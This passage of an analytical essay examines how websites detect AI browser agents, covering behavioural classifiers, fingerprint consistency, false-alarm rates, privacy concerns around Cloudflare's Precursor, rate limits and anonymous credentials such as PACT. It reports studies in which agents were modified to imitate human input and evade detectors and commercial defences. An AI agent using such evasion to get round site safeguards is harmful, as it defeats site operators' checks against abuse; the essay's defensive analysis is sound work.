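*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), a guide for behavioural researchers, described keystroke and mouse patterns as hard for agents to fake consistently, but noted that newer models had begun to vary their mouse movements. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the difficulty of faking these patterns depends on how much of an agent's software its developer is willing to change.

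Zhu and colleagues changed only how their phone agents swiped, tapped and paused. On social media apps, one measure of swipe shape distinguished agents from people with 99.7% accuracy before the changes and 55% after, where guessing would give 50%. But the better of two classifiers that combined 24 measures never fell below 94.5% accuracy. Disguising the pauses also introduced a repetitive pattern that made the agents easier to detect in another way. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents can imitate people well without performing worse, which seems too optimistic given these results.

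Choudhary and colleagues caught every agent, even at the highest of their five levels of imitation. But all their sessions ran through Playwright, and the detectors were picking up traces left by that library.

Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026), in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, built a research agent that avoided leaving those traces by altering both its browser and its input. The behavioural classifier that Wang and colleagues released with *FP-Agent* labelled all 30 of the agent's test sessions as human.

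An agent can get past a detector without behaving like a person, so the researchers also trained new classifiers on the agent's own output to distinguish it from human recordings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.68 for typing and 0.72 for pointer movement, compared with at least 0.998 for older imitation tools. Classifiers trained only on the older tools did no better than guessing against the new agent.

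So a site can regain some of its ability to detect agents, but it first needs examples of the new imitation. Even then, a score of about 0.7 is far too low to justify blocking anybody. Each score is for one piece of typing or one pointer movement, and a site might do better by combining many of them from the same visit.

The agent's timing between actions still varied less than a person's. On a form that revealed new fields as it was filled in, the agent responded after 3.3 to 4.2 seconds, while people took 2.2 to 9.0 seconds. The comparison involved only five agent runs and six human sessions, but the regularity came from the agent's planning, which is harder to disguise than a pointer movement.

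Zhu and colleagues expect classifiers to move in this direction by looking for signs of curiosity, distraction and indecision over a longer visit. Those signs would still be by-products, because an agent can buy a kettle with or without hesitating over it. A developer could therefore add the hesitation, though the purchase would take longer.

### Consistency across several layers

One reply is that an imitator has to get everything right at once. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) describes a way to catch disguised bots by finding contradictions in what they report. For example, a visitor may claim to use an iPhone but report no touch input, or have a network address in one region and a clock set for another. Contradictions can also appear over time, as when the same cookie comes back from a machine with a different amount of memory.

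Kang and colleagues make this argument for MARK. They rate connection settings as the hardest to fake, followed by behaviour, and rate timing and headers as moderately hard. They think an agent that faked only some of these would probably give inconsistent signals, but they left testing this to future work.

Nilforushan and colleagues ran the closest test so far. At least one of their checks still detected the agent when they changed only the browser or only the behaviour, but the agent passed every check they tried when they changed both. This supports the claim that partial imitation fails, but it also suggests that a capable developer can achieve full imitation.

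The results from Nilforushan and colleagues also cast doubt on the ranking of layers by how hard they are to fake. Connection settings rank as the hardest, but many agents may not need to fake them, because an agent that runs in a genuine browser automatically has genuine settings. In all 18 set-ups the study compared, including unmodified browsers, the connection settings matched the type of browser the visitor claimed to use.

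The researchers also sent their agent to live websites protected by commercial defences, and it opened the page in 71 of 80 tasks (89%). The best earlier result was 77%, but other people measured it on a different date. The test counted only whether the page opened, so a site might still have detected the agent later.

Building such an agent takes considerable expertise, but once one developer has done the work, many others can use the result. Most agent developers don't seem to have tried. Wang and colleagues found that the seven products in their study did not actively evade detection as supplied, but four of them (Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern) did not participate in Web Bot Auth. Behavioural detection is most useful against agents like these, which neither declare themselves nor make a serious effort to look human.

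### What a browser and a website can observe

A content blocker runs on the user's own machine, where a suitably modified browser can record what a tracking company's script does.

A website is in the opposite position. It sends a detection script to a machine that the visitor controls and has to rely on what that machine returns. In the scenario that Nilforushan and colleagues consider, the agent's operator can alter the browser, study the site's scripts and adapt to them, but the site can't inspect the operator's machine. A pointer event is only the browser's report that a pointer moved, and the site can't independently check that a person moved it.

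The site resembles a tracker in that it runs a data-collecting script in other people's browsers. If a visitor's content blocker stops that script, the site receives no behavioural data, which could equally mean that the visitor is a crawler that doesn't run scripts.

The site can reliably observe what happens on its own server. An agent has to request every page it copies and submit every fake review it posts. Its operator can slow these requests down or spread them over many addresses, but can't skip them. Of everything a site can observe, these actions are most like a tracker sending its data, because they are what the operator wants done. They show what a visitor is doing, but often not whether the visitor is a person or a program.

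Content blockers similarly cannot detect when a site forwards data to a tracking company from its own server. Observing behaviour worked for scripts partly because much of the tracking still took place in the browser in 2019.

### Labelled examples and what they mean

Chen and colleagues could use existing filter lists as labels, while researchers studying agents had to run each product themselves to get labels. The agent labels are therefore more reliable, but they cover only the products and versions those researchers ran.

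Nilforushan and colleagues tested the *FP-Agent* classifier outside that range, on several browsers with ordinary automated input, and it labelled none of those sessions as human. This is some evidence that the difference between people and agents extends to new software. But the classifier usually labelled the sessions as Manus or Browser Use, so a site that acted on the name could have blamed the wrong company.

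Even a correct name is less informative than a match on a filter list. Scripts are listed because somebody judged them unwanted, so a script that matches an entry can be presumed unwanted too. The label "Comet" identifies only the product the visitor is using, not whether the visit is unwanted.

When platforms act on the product alone, they can affect many people who have done nothing wrong. Zhu and colleagues report that when Doubao Mobile Assistant, a phone agent, began carrying out tasks across several apps, it triggered the security systems of WeChat and other large platforms, which restricted many accounts.

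### Counterparts to the five escapes

Each way in which a script escapes an address list has a rough counterpart among AI agents:

| How a script escapes | Counterpart for an agent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to a new address | Using a new name, network address or signing domain | The agent's operator can't take over a trusted name without its private key |
| Inlining | Running in the user's own browser | The agent does have an address, but it belongs to a customer |
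| Bundling | Sharing a session with a person | The person and the agent can take turns, and the customer wants both |
| Sharing code with other programs | Using the same automation library or model as other products | The shared code doesn't determine what the agent does |
| Obfuscation | Producing human-like input | Imitation changes the very behaviour that the detector matches |

A content blocker that matches URLs can't block an inlined script without blocking the whole page. An agent in the user's browser creates a similar problem for a website, because it shares the user's network address, cookies and login, and blocking any of these blocks the user too. Behaviour is the main evidence left in both cases, but a website can't attribute a click to an agent as certainly as a browser can attribute an action to a script.

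Shared code helps a content blocker because, if a tracking library appears in 50 programs, one signature may recognise it in all of them, and the library tracks people in each. A shared automation library helps a site recognise automation, but not identify the product using it. Castle could easily tell that a basic Browserbase session was automated, but found nothing to distinguish it from any other Playwright session in the cloud. Playwright is also a general tool that developers use to test their own websites, so detecting it reveals little about anyone's intentions.

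The comparison fails most clearly on obfuscation. Encrypting a tracker's code changes its appearance, but the tracker still performs the actions in its signature, so the signature still matches. An AI agent can use human-like input to replace the typing and pointer patterns that a classifier has learned to look for, and still complete a task such as booking a flight. Address lists have the same weakness, because an operator can change the agent's address without changing the task.

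### A session shared by a person and an agent

Castle found that control of Perplexity's Comet browser can pass from the user to the assistant and back during a visit, with no change in the browser's fingerprint. Suppose a customer using Comet logs in to an airline's website, compares fares and picks a flight, making 12 clicks. She then asks the assistant to fill in the passenger details, which takes it eight clicks. She checks the form and presses "Buy".

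A detector might measure the share of clicks that follow a continuous pointer movement. In the recordings by Wang and colleagues, people produced such movements and agents didn't. If all 13 of the customer's clicks follow one and none of the assistant's eight do, the share for the whole visit is 13 out of 21, or 62%, which is typical of neither a person nor an agent. A classifier trained only on visits made entirely by one or the other may choose either label, and neither would describe the visit accurately.

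Judging smaller pieces of a session helps, as it does with bundled scripts. Eight consecutive clicks without pointer movement stand out, even if the session's average doesn't. But the signature study had a natural unit, because a browser can detect when one script stops running and another starts. The airline has to guess when control passed between the person and the agent, and a very short piece contains too little evidence.

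When Castle tested Comet, the browser added a "Stop Comet Assistant" button to the page while the assistant was in control. The site's own scripts could detect the button and so identify when the assistant was acting. This signal too is a by-product, and Castle didn't know how long it would last. Comet could also notify the site whenever its assistant took over, but that would be a declaration and depend on Perplexity's cooperation.

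Suppose the airline does identify the assistant's part of the visit correctly. If its rules forbid automated purchases, this customer hasn't broken them, because she pressed "Buy" herself. If she had filled in the form and left the last click to the assistant, even more of the behaviour in the visit would have been human, but the purchase would have broken the rule. The airline therefore needs to know who performed a particular action, which it can't determine from the overall mix of human and automated behaviour.

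Even filling in fields without keystrokes may be an ambiguous sign of a bot. Password managers do it too, and few airlines would want to treat people who use them as bots.

A survey researcher would judge the same mixture differently. The 2025 guide for behavioural researchers calls it "partial LLM mediation" when a language model does some of a participant's work, and recommends recording when participants switch windows to help detect it. If the study is about how people think, a single answer from a model may spoil the data, even if the participant typed everything else. The airline mainly needs to know that its customer agreed to pay, so it could ask her to confirm the purchase and let the assistant do the rest.

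Content blockers also try to remove one part of a bundle and keep the other, but they do so for the user, who wants the page without the tracker. The airline's customer wants the assistant's help, so if the airline removes the assistant, it is acting for itself and possibly against her wishes.

### Whether a fingerprint is another kind of label

A site that uses a classifier to identify a visitor as Comet, and then blocks Comet, is still relying on a provenance label. The label is inferred from behaviour rather than declared in a user-agent string, but either way the site treats every Comet user alike. Wang and colleagues propose something close to this when they describe *FP-Agent* as a fallback that can attribute unsigned traffic to a specific agent. Privacy Badger also turns observed behaviour into labels for domains.

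This objection seems right about classifiers that identify specific products. It is weaker against classifiers that only separate people from programs, because the label "automated" doesn't identify a source. But neither kind shows whether the visitor is doing anything wrong.

Chen and colleagues' behavioural signatures also identify scripts that are already known, but the objection is weaker there because a script's code largely determines what it does. A copy of Google Analytics collects data about visitors on any site that runs it. Browser Use can book a flight for one person and post fake reviews for another, with the same typing rhythm both times, so recognising the agent reveals much less about its conduct.

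A site can infer an agent's name without the operator's cooperation, which is an advantage over relying on a declared name. But an inferred name is less certain than a signature, because a classifier's output is a probability that a company can dispute. If a site mistakes an agent for Manus, as the *FP-Agent* classifier did in tests by Nilforushan and colleagues, the agent's operator can correct the mistake only by declaring what the agent is.

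## False alarms, privacy and rules about conduct

If a site misidentifies an AI agent, the company behind the agent can start signing its requests. If the site mistakes a person for an agent, the person can't do that, because people don't sign their web requests. On a busy site, even a very accurate detector can make this mistake thousands of times.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a site gets a million visits, and undeclared agents account for 2% of them. Agents then make 20,000 visits and people make 980,000. The table compares two detectors that both catch 99% of the agent visits but differ in how often they wrongly flag people:

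| | Flags 1% of human visits | Flags 0.1% of human visits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent visits flagged | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| Human visits flagged | 9,800 | 980 |
| All alarms | 29,600 | 20,780 |
| Share of alarms that are people | 33% | 5% |

The first detector correctly classifies 99% of agent visits and 99% of human visits, yet a third of its alarms are false because there are 49 human visits for every agent visit. Catching the 200 agents it misses would hardly change its precision of 67%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% of human visits raises precision to 95%. If agents made only 0.2% of all visits, 83% of the first detector's alarms would be false.

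The harm from a false alarm depends on what the site does next. A puzzle inconveniences a person less than a block page does, but it may no longer keep agents out. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) reports that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe harsher responses that Cloudflare planned to offer by late 2026, including one that gives unwanted bots fake prices or stock levels. A customer mistaken for a bot can tell from a block page that something has gone wrong, but one shown a fake price may just shop elsewhere.

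### How much traffic is automated

The 2% in this example is an assumption, and the published figures on bot traffic are a poor guide to the true number. The best known, Cloudflare's 57.5% for June 2026, covers only requests for HTML pages. rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) relays Davi Ottenheimer's criticism that Cloudflare's own dashboard still showed about two-thirds of all traffic coming from people. That is close to the figure in FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025), which used Cloudflare's data from the year before, so part of the apparent jump in bot traffic may come from comparing two different measures. The security company Imperva put bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025, but Digital Applied (2026) notes that Imperva's count includes calls made by apps.

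These figures also count requests, while a detector has to classify visitors. If 90 people open five pages each and one crawler opens 600, the crawler makes 57% of the requests but is only one visitor in 91.

Most bots aren't browsing agents. In 2025, AI bots other than Google's crawler made 4.2% of HTML requests, according to Cloudflare. Ottenheimer found that agents acting for users were the smallest of Cloudflare's categories of AI traffic. Botcrawl objects that Cloudflare's bot counts are too low because they miss automation that looks human, which is counted as human traffic. Undeclared agents are especially likely to be miscounted this way, and a site could count them reliably only if it could already detect them reliably.

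### What a perfect score on 109 visits can show

Site operators could accept a low base rate if they knew that their detector almost never flagged people, but the published experiments are too small to establish this. Wang and colleagues had 546 recordings of people and set aside a fifth of their data for testing, so they tested their classifier on roughly 109 human visits. It classified all of them correctly when it used browser and behavioural features together.

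A much worse detector could have done the same by luck. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of human visits, its chance of getting 109 independent visits right is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁹

If the false-alarm rate were 2.7%, the chance of a perfect score on 109 human visits would be about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, such a score therefore rules out only rates above 2.7%. On the imaginary site, a rate of 2.7% would produce 26,460 false alarms, more than the total number of agent visits. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would have required about 3,000 human visits without a mistake.

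Even 2.7% is too optimistic a limit, because the visits weren't independent: the same 56 students made all of them, nearly ten each. *FP-Agent* describes an 80–20 split but doesn't say whether all of a student's recordings were kept on the same side of it.

If the classifier was tested only on students who were absent from its training data, the test included only about 11 students. A perfect result on 11 people could still come from a detector that consistently misjudges as many as 24% of the population. If the researchers split the recordings at random, the test included more students, but the classifier had almost certainly seen them and their computers in training. The students' recordings contained 57 different browser fingerprints, or about one per student.

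A site could learn little from either kind of split about how the classifier performs on people who were not in its training data. Wang and colleagues published their data, so another team could use those fingerprints to group the recordings roughly by student and repeat the test.

### People who resemble agents

The features that *FP-Agent* relies on most suggest which visitors it might misclassify. The most important was whether the visitor had pasted anything, followed by how much the curve of the pointer's path varied, then how long the visitor held keys down and how long they waited between keystrokes.

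Many people's behaviour doesn't match the "human" version of these features. Someone who can't use a mouse may press Tab until a button is selected and then press Enter, which leaves no pointer path. Blind people who use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud, often navigate this way. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, much as a password manager fills in a login. The classifier weighs many features together, so one unusual habit doesn't necessarily decide the result, but a blind customer who uses a password manager may have several.

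One check in Cloudflare's Precursor, a detector released in 2026, could affect the same people. Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that it confirms that keyboard events occur only when a text field is selected. People who navigate by keyboard constantly press keys outside text fields. Elmore and Wolters don't say how much this check counts or whether it makes an exception for navigation keys.

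Readers raised similar worries in the comments on BrianFagioli's *Cloudflare Precursor Watches Your Mouse and Keyboard*. One predicted trouble for people who steer the pointer with a joystick or eye-tracking software, because the pointer may move in a straight line. Another complained that existing detectors always flagged them as a bot for typing and clicking too fast.

These are predictions and anecdotes. Measured error rates would be much better evidence, but Wang and colleagues report none for people who use assistive technology, and they acknowledge that their sample of undergraduates is narrow. The Precursor announcement gives no false-alarm rate.

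An average false-alarm rate could hide errors concentrated in one group, as it can with detectors of AI-written text. Suppose 2% of the human visits to the imaginary site came from people who navigate by keyboard. If the detector flagged half of those visits and no other human visits, it would produce the same 9,800 false alarms as in the table. Its overall false-alarm rate would still be 1%, but the same people would be flagged repeatedly.

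People who protect their privacy already have this experience. According to Mozilla, someone who uses a private window, a VPN (a service that hides a user's network address) or strong defences against fingerprinting often meets registration demands, block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs. This happens because these tools remove the information that sites use to tell people from bots. Mozilla doesn't give rates either.

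### Watching every visitor

A content blocker protects its user from scripts that record what people do. Behavioural detection requires such a script, and the site has to run it on every visitor, because it can't tell which ones are agents until it has recorded their behaviour.

Precursor does this on a large scale. Cloudflare started offering it to all customers on July 13, 2026, according to the company's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Lee and Elmore report that Precursor made 206 million evaluations in one day across 73,438 zones (roughly equivalent to domains).

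When a site turns Precursor on, Cloudflare adds a script to the site's pages as they pass through its network. The script records pointer movement, the timing of keystrokes, changes of focus from one part of the page to another, and whether the page is visible. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* also lists scrolling and clipboard use. The script sends this information to Cloudflare at regular intervals throughout the visit, so a bot can't clear its record by reloading the page.

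Elmore and Wolters say that human movement is hard to imitate because the body constrains it. A wrist turns in an arc, a hand trembles slightly, and a person needs a moment to react to what appears on the screen. Bots tend to move in straight lines or perfect curves.

A site can use Precursor only to collect information, or it can let the results affect what visitors are allowed to do. In the second mode, which Cloudflare's *Precursor* calls "Armed", the system can make a visitor who has already passed a check take another during the same visit.

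Precursor's script would be difficult to block with an address list because Cloudflare puts it in the site's own page, so there is no third-party file to fetch. Cloudflare also obfuscates the script and rebuilds it for each response. Precursor is a security product, but trackers have also used inlining and obfuscation, in their case to escape filter lists. A blocker might still recognise the address to which the script sends its reports.

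Cloudflare says that Precursor records typing rhythm without recording which keys a person presses, evaluates overall patterns, and doesn't tie the signals to accounts, login identities or lasting profiles. If so, Precursor wouldn't count as tracking under W3C's definition, which requires data from several contexts, though it might under WebKit's broader one.

CyberInsider's *Cloudflare expands behavioral tracking to fight AI bots, says user privacy protected* points out that Precursor extends monitoring from logins and checkouts to routine browsing. Visitors may not know about the monitoring unless the site mentions it in a privacy notice.

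Leaving out which keys were pressed doesn't make the data anonymous. Wang and colleagues took their pointer features from a system that verifies a computer's user by their mouse movements, and their typing features from research on identifying people by keystroke timing. The same measurements can therefore help identify a particular person, and visitors have to trust Cloudflare not to use them that way. Cloudflare acknowledges that information collected to detect bots can also be used for tracking.

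In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a site reads information from a visitor's device, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for. A bank could more easily argue that it is necessary for a login page than a newspaper could for every article. The General Data Protection Regulation requires sites to tell people what personal data they collect. It recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but sets stricter conditions for behavioural data used to identify a particular person. Cloudflare's promise not to build lasting profiles therefore matters legally as well as ethically.

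### Judging what a visitor does

A site could avoid much of this monitoring by paying less attention to whether a visitor is human. Cloudflare argues for this on the grounds that some bots are wanted and some humans are not. It suggests that a site's owner needs to know instead whether traffic is part of an attack, whether a crawler's load is in proportion to the readers it sends back, or whether somebody is cheating advertisers. A person can cause any of these problems, just as a bot can.

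Lee and Elmore try to make this practical by separating risk from trust. Risk is the chance that a particular action will do harm, and it can change from moment to moment. Trust depends on reputation and builds over time. They compare a site to somebody at home whose doorbell rings repeatedly late at night. The ringing is alarming, but the person will open the door if the door camera shows a best friend from next door.

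In this example, the person inside recognises the friend's face and lets them in. If a stranger rang in the same way, the person inside might call the police. A trust-based policy therefore still needs some way to connect a visitor with their past conduct, even if the visitor earned their good reputation by behaving well.

Known crawlers already have such a connection, since they declare or sign their identity. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced continuous checks on whether these bots respect robots.txt and the HTTP code 429, which a server sends to a client that has made too many requests. A bot that abuses its verified status can lose it. This gives a company whose crawler needs access to many sites a strong incentive to comply, but has little effect on an operator who never declared a bot.

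Lee and Elmore also call Precursor trust-based because it considers a whole session. By their own definitions, though, it seems closer to a longer and more careful measurement of risk, because a visitor can't build up a reputation from one session to the next if Cloudflare keeps its promise not to link the data to lasting profiles.

### Limits on requests and actions

The simplest conduct rule limits how many requests a visitor can make. Cloudflare gives the example of a server that can handle 100 requests per second and receives 200. It has to drop half of them, and without information about the senders, it can only pick which ones at random.

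A fairer system gives each visitor an allowance, but the site has to decide what counts as one visitor. Many sites use the network address, which an entire office or thousands of VPN customers can share. A site can give a shared address a larger allowance, such as 100 requests per second where a single user would get 10, but it has to guess how many people use that address.

A scraper can get around the limit by spreading its requests over many addresses. If a shop has 50,000 product pages and allows 60 page requests per hour from each address, a scraper with one address would need almost five weeks to copy them all. With 1,000 addresses, it could finish in 50 minutes, using each one to request only 50 pages.

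Other limits apply to particular actions. A ticket seller can cap the number of tickets per account, an airline can ask for confirmation before payment, and a shop can accept reviews only from customers who bought the product. Similarly, a site using Precursor can leave most pages open and require a check only at the checkout.

Rules about conduct treat a customer who uses a screen reader like any other, because they don't depend on how somebody presses a button. They can still produce false alarms. For example, a teacher buying 30 tickets for a class would exceed a limit meant for touts. But the seller can publish the limit, and the teacher can understand it and ask for an exception. By contrast, somebody rejected by a classifier for an unusual typing rhythm may never learn the reason.

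Limits on actions work best when a single action does the damage. If 1,000 accounts each buy a cheap product and post one believable review, none of them breaks a rule, but together they can mislead every customer. To detect this, the shop has to link the accounts, perhaps through payment details or timing, which again means identifying the visitors.

A site also can't enforce a rule about what happens to its content afterwards, such as a ban on using it as training data, because it can't see what a visitor does with a page.

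### The rate limit trilemma

Reputation and rate limits both require a site to recognise returning visitors, which conflicts with anonymous browsing. Cloudflare describes this as a trilemma in which web access can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability.

- **Decentralised and anonymous:** This is how the web works by default. Anyone can visit without permission or a name, but a visitor whom a site blocks can come back as somebody new.
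- **Decentralised and accountable:** A visitor logs in through an account with another company. The site can then block the account, but the visitor is no longer anonymous, and the other company learns which sites the visitor uses.
- **Anonymous and accountable:** A visitor proves good standing without giving a name. Somebody has to decide who can issue such proofs and what happens to an issuer who vouches for abusers.

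Cloudflare doesn't prove that decentralisation, anonymity and accountability can't coexist, and it seems to be aiming for all three. It calls decentralisation mandatory on the open web, proposes credentials that are both anonymous and accountable, and admits that it doesn't yet fully know how to build such a system. It hopes that many competing issuers could provide enough decentralisation.

### Proving good standing without a name

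Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* (2026) traces the idea of authentication without identification to the cryptographer David Chaum in the 1980s. An issuer checks something about a user, such as whether they have solved a puzzle, and gives them a token. The user can later show the token to a website, but neither the website nor the issuer can work out which user received it.

One way to do this is a blind signature. Here is a toy version with tiny numbers, in which the issuer's public key consists of 33 and 3, and its private key is 7:

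1. The user's browser picks a random token, 17, and a random disguise, 2. It calculates 17 × 2³ = 136, divides by 33, and sends the issuer the remainder, 4.
2. The issuer signs this number with its private key. It calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33, and returns the remainder, 16.
3. The browser removes the disguise by dividing 16 by 2. The result, 8, is a valid signature for the token 17.
4. The browser later gives a website the numbers 17 and 8. The website calculates 8³ = 512, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 17, which confirms the signature.

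The issuer saw only 4 and 16, while the website sees only 17 and 8. Even if they share these numbers, they can't match the two pairs, because a different disguise could have turned another user's token into 4. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also record spent tokens so that nobody can use one twice.

The Privacy Pass standard uses tokens of this kind, and Cloudflare handles billions of them a day. They suit one-off checks better than continuing limits. If someone gets 100 tokens from an issuer and starts abusing a site after using two, the site can't cancel the other 98.

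Anonymous Credit Tokens are designed to solve this problem. The user holds a credential with a hidden balance, and each time they present it, the site returns a version with a higher or lower balance. The site can check that the balance is high enough without learning the amount or linking one visit to the next. Schlesinger explains in *Anonymous Credit Tokens* that an issuer can revoke a token by refusing to refund it, and reports that Cloudflare and Google were exploring the method as a way to limit AI agents.

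### PACT and its critics

In June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was working with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify on Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which would combine these ideas. Mozilla published a sketch of the design. Suppose a VPN subscriber wants to read a newspaper that often blocks VPN users:

1. The VPN company knows that the reader pays for a subscription. It acts as an "Anchor" and gives the reader's browser some endorsements.
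2. The browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential from the newspaper's "Moderator", which may be the newspaper itself or a company that serves several sites. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for the reader, but not which one.
3. The browser shows the credential as the reader opens articles. The Moderator can increase the reader's allowance after good behaviour, reduce it, or refuse to renew the credential.

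An AI agent could carry its user's credential, so that its actions would count against the user's allowance. The newspaper would then not need to find out whether a person or an agent was reading. Alternatively, the company that runs the agent could act as an Anchor and vouch for it.

The system depends on endorsements being scarce. If somebody could create 1,000 identities for free, a limit on each would be useless. If a subscription cost $5, the scraper that needed 1,000 addresses to copy the shop's catalogue would have to spend $5,000 on endorsements. That might discourage someone who only wants to compare prices, but a ticket tout could treat it as a business expense.

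Hiding the Anchor protects the reader but makes weak Anchors harder to deal with. A Moderator can't give more initial access to people with better endorsements, so it has to set everyone's first allowance to suit the least reliable Anchor it accepts. Mozilla proposes encrypted statistics that would show how much abuse comes through each Anchor without exposing individual users.

rud.is accepts most of the cryptography but objects to the lack of rules about who can issue tokens. It expects people to farm tokens and sell them. Issuers could respond by limiting how many each device gets, but to count devices they would need a stable identifier, which could lead to requiring approved hardware. Mozilla explicitly wants to avoid this, and suggests phone numbers, subscriptions and established accounts as alternatives. Those would still exclude some people.

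rud.is also argues that an optional token can become compulsory without anyone deciding that it should. As more visitors carry one, each site has more reason to distrust those who don't. Archives, security researchers, feed readers and Tor users might all lose access this way. Mozilla's answer is that people without endorsements could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do now. Nothing in the design would oblige a site to keep those options easy, and Cloudflare concedes that "Infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties."

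An anonymous credential also provides only limited accountability. A site can withdraw access from somebody who has behaved badly, which works against a scraper that needs to return thousands of times. It would have been little use to the police in Philadelphia, who received a single false murder tip. They could have refused to renew the sender's credential, but they couldn't have used it to find the sender and ask about the tip.
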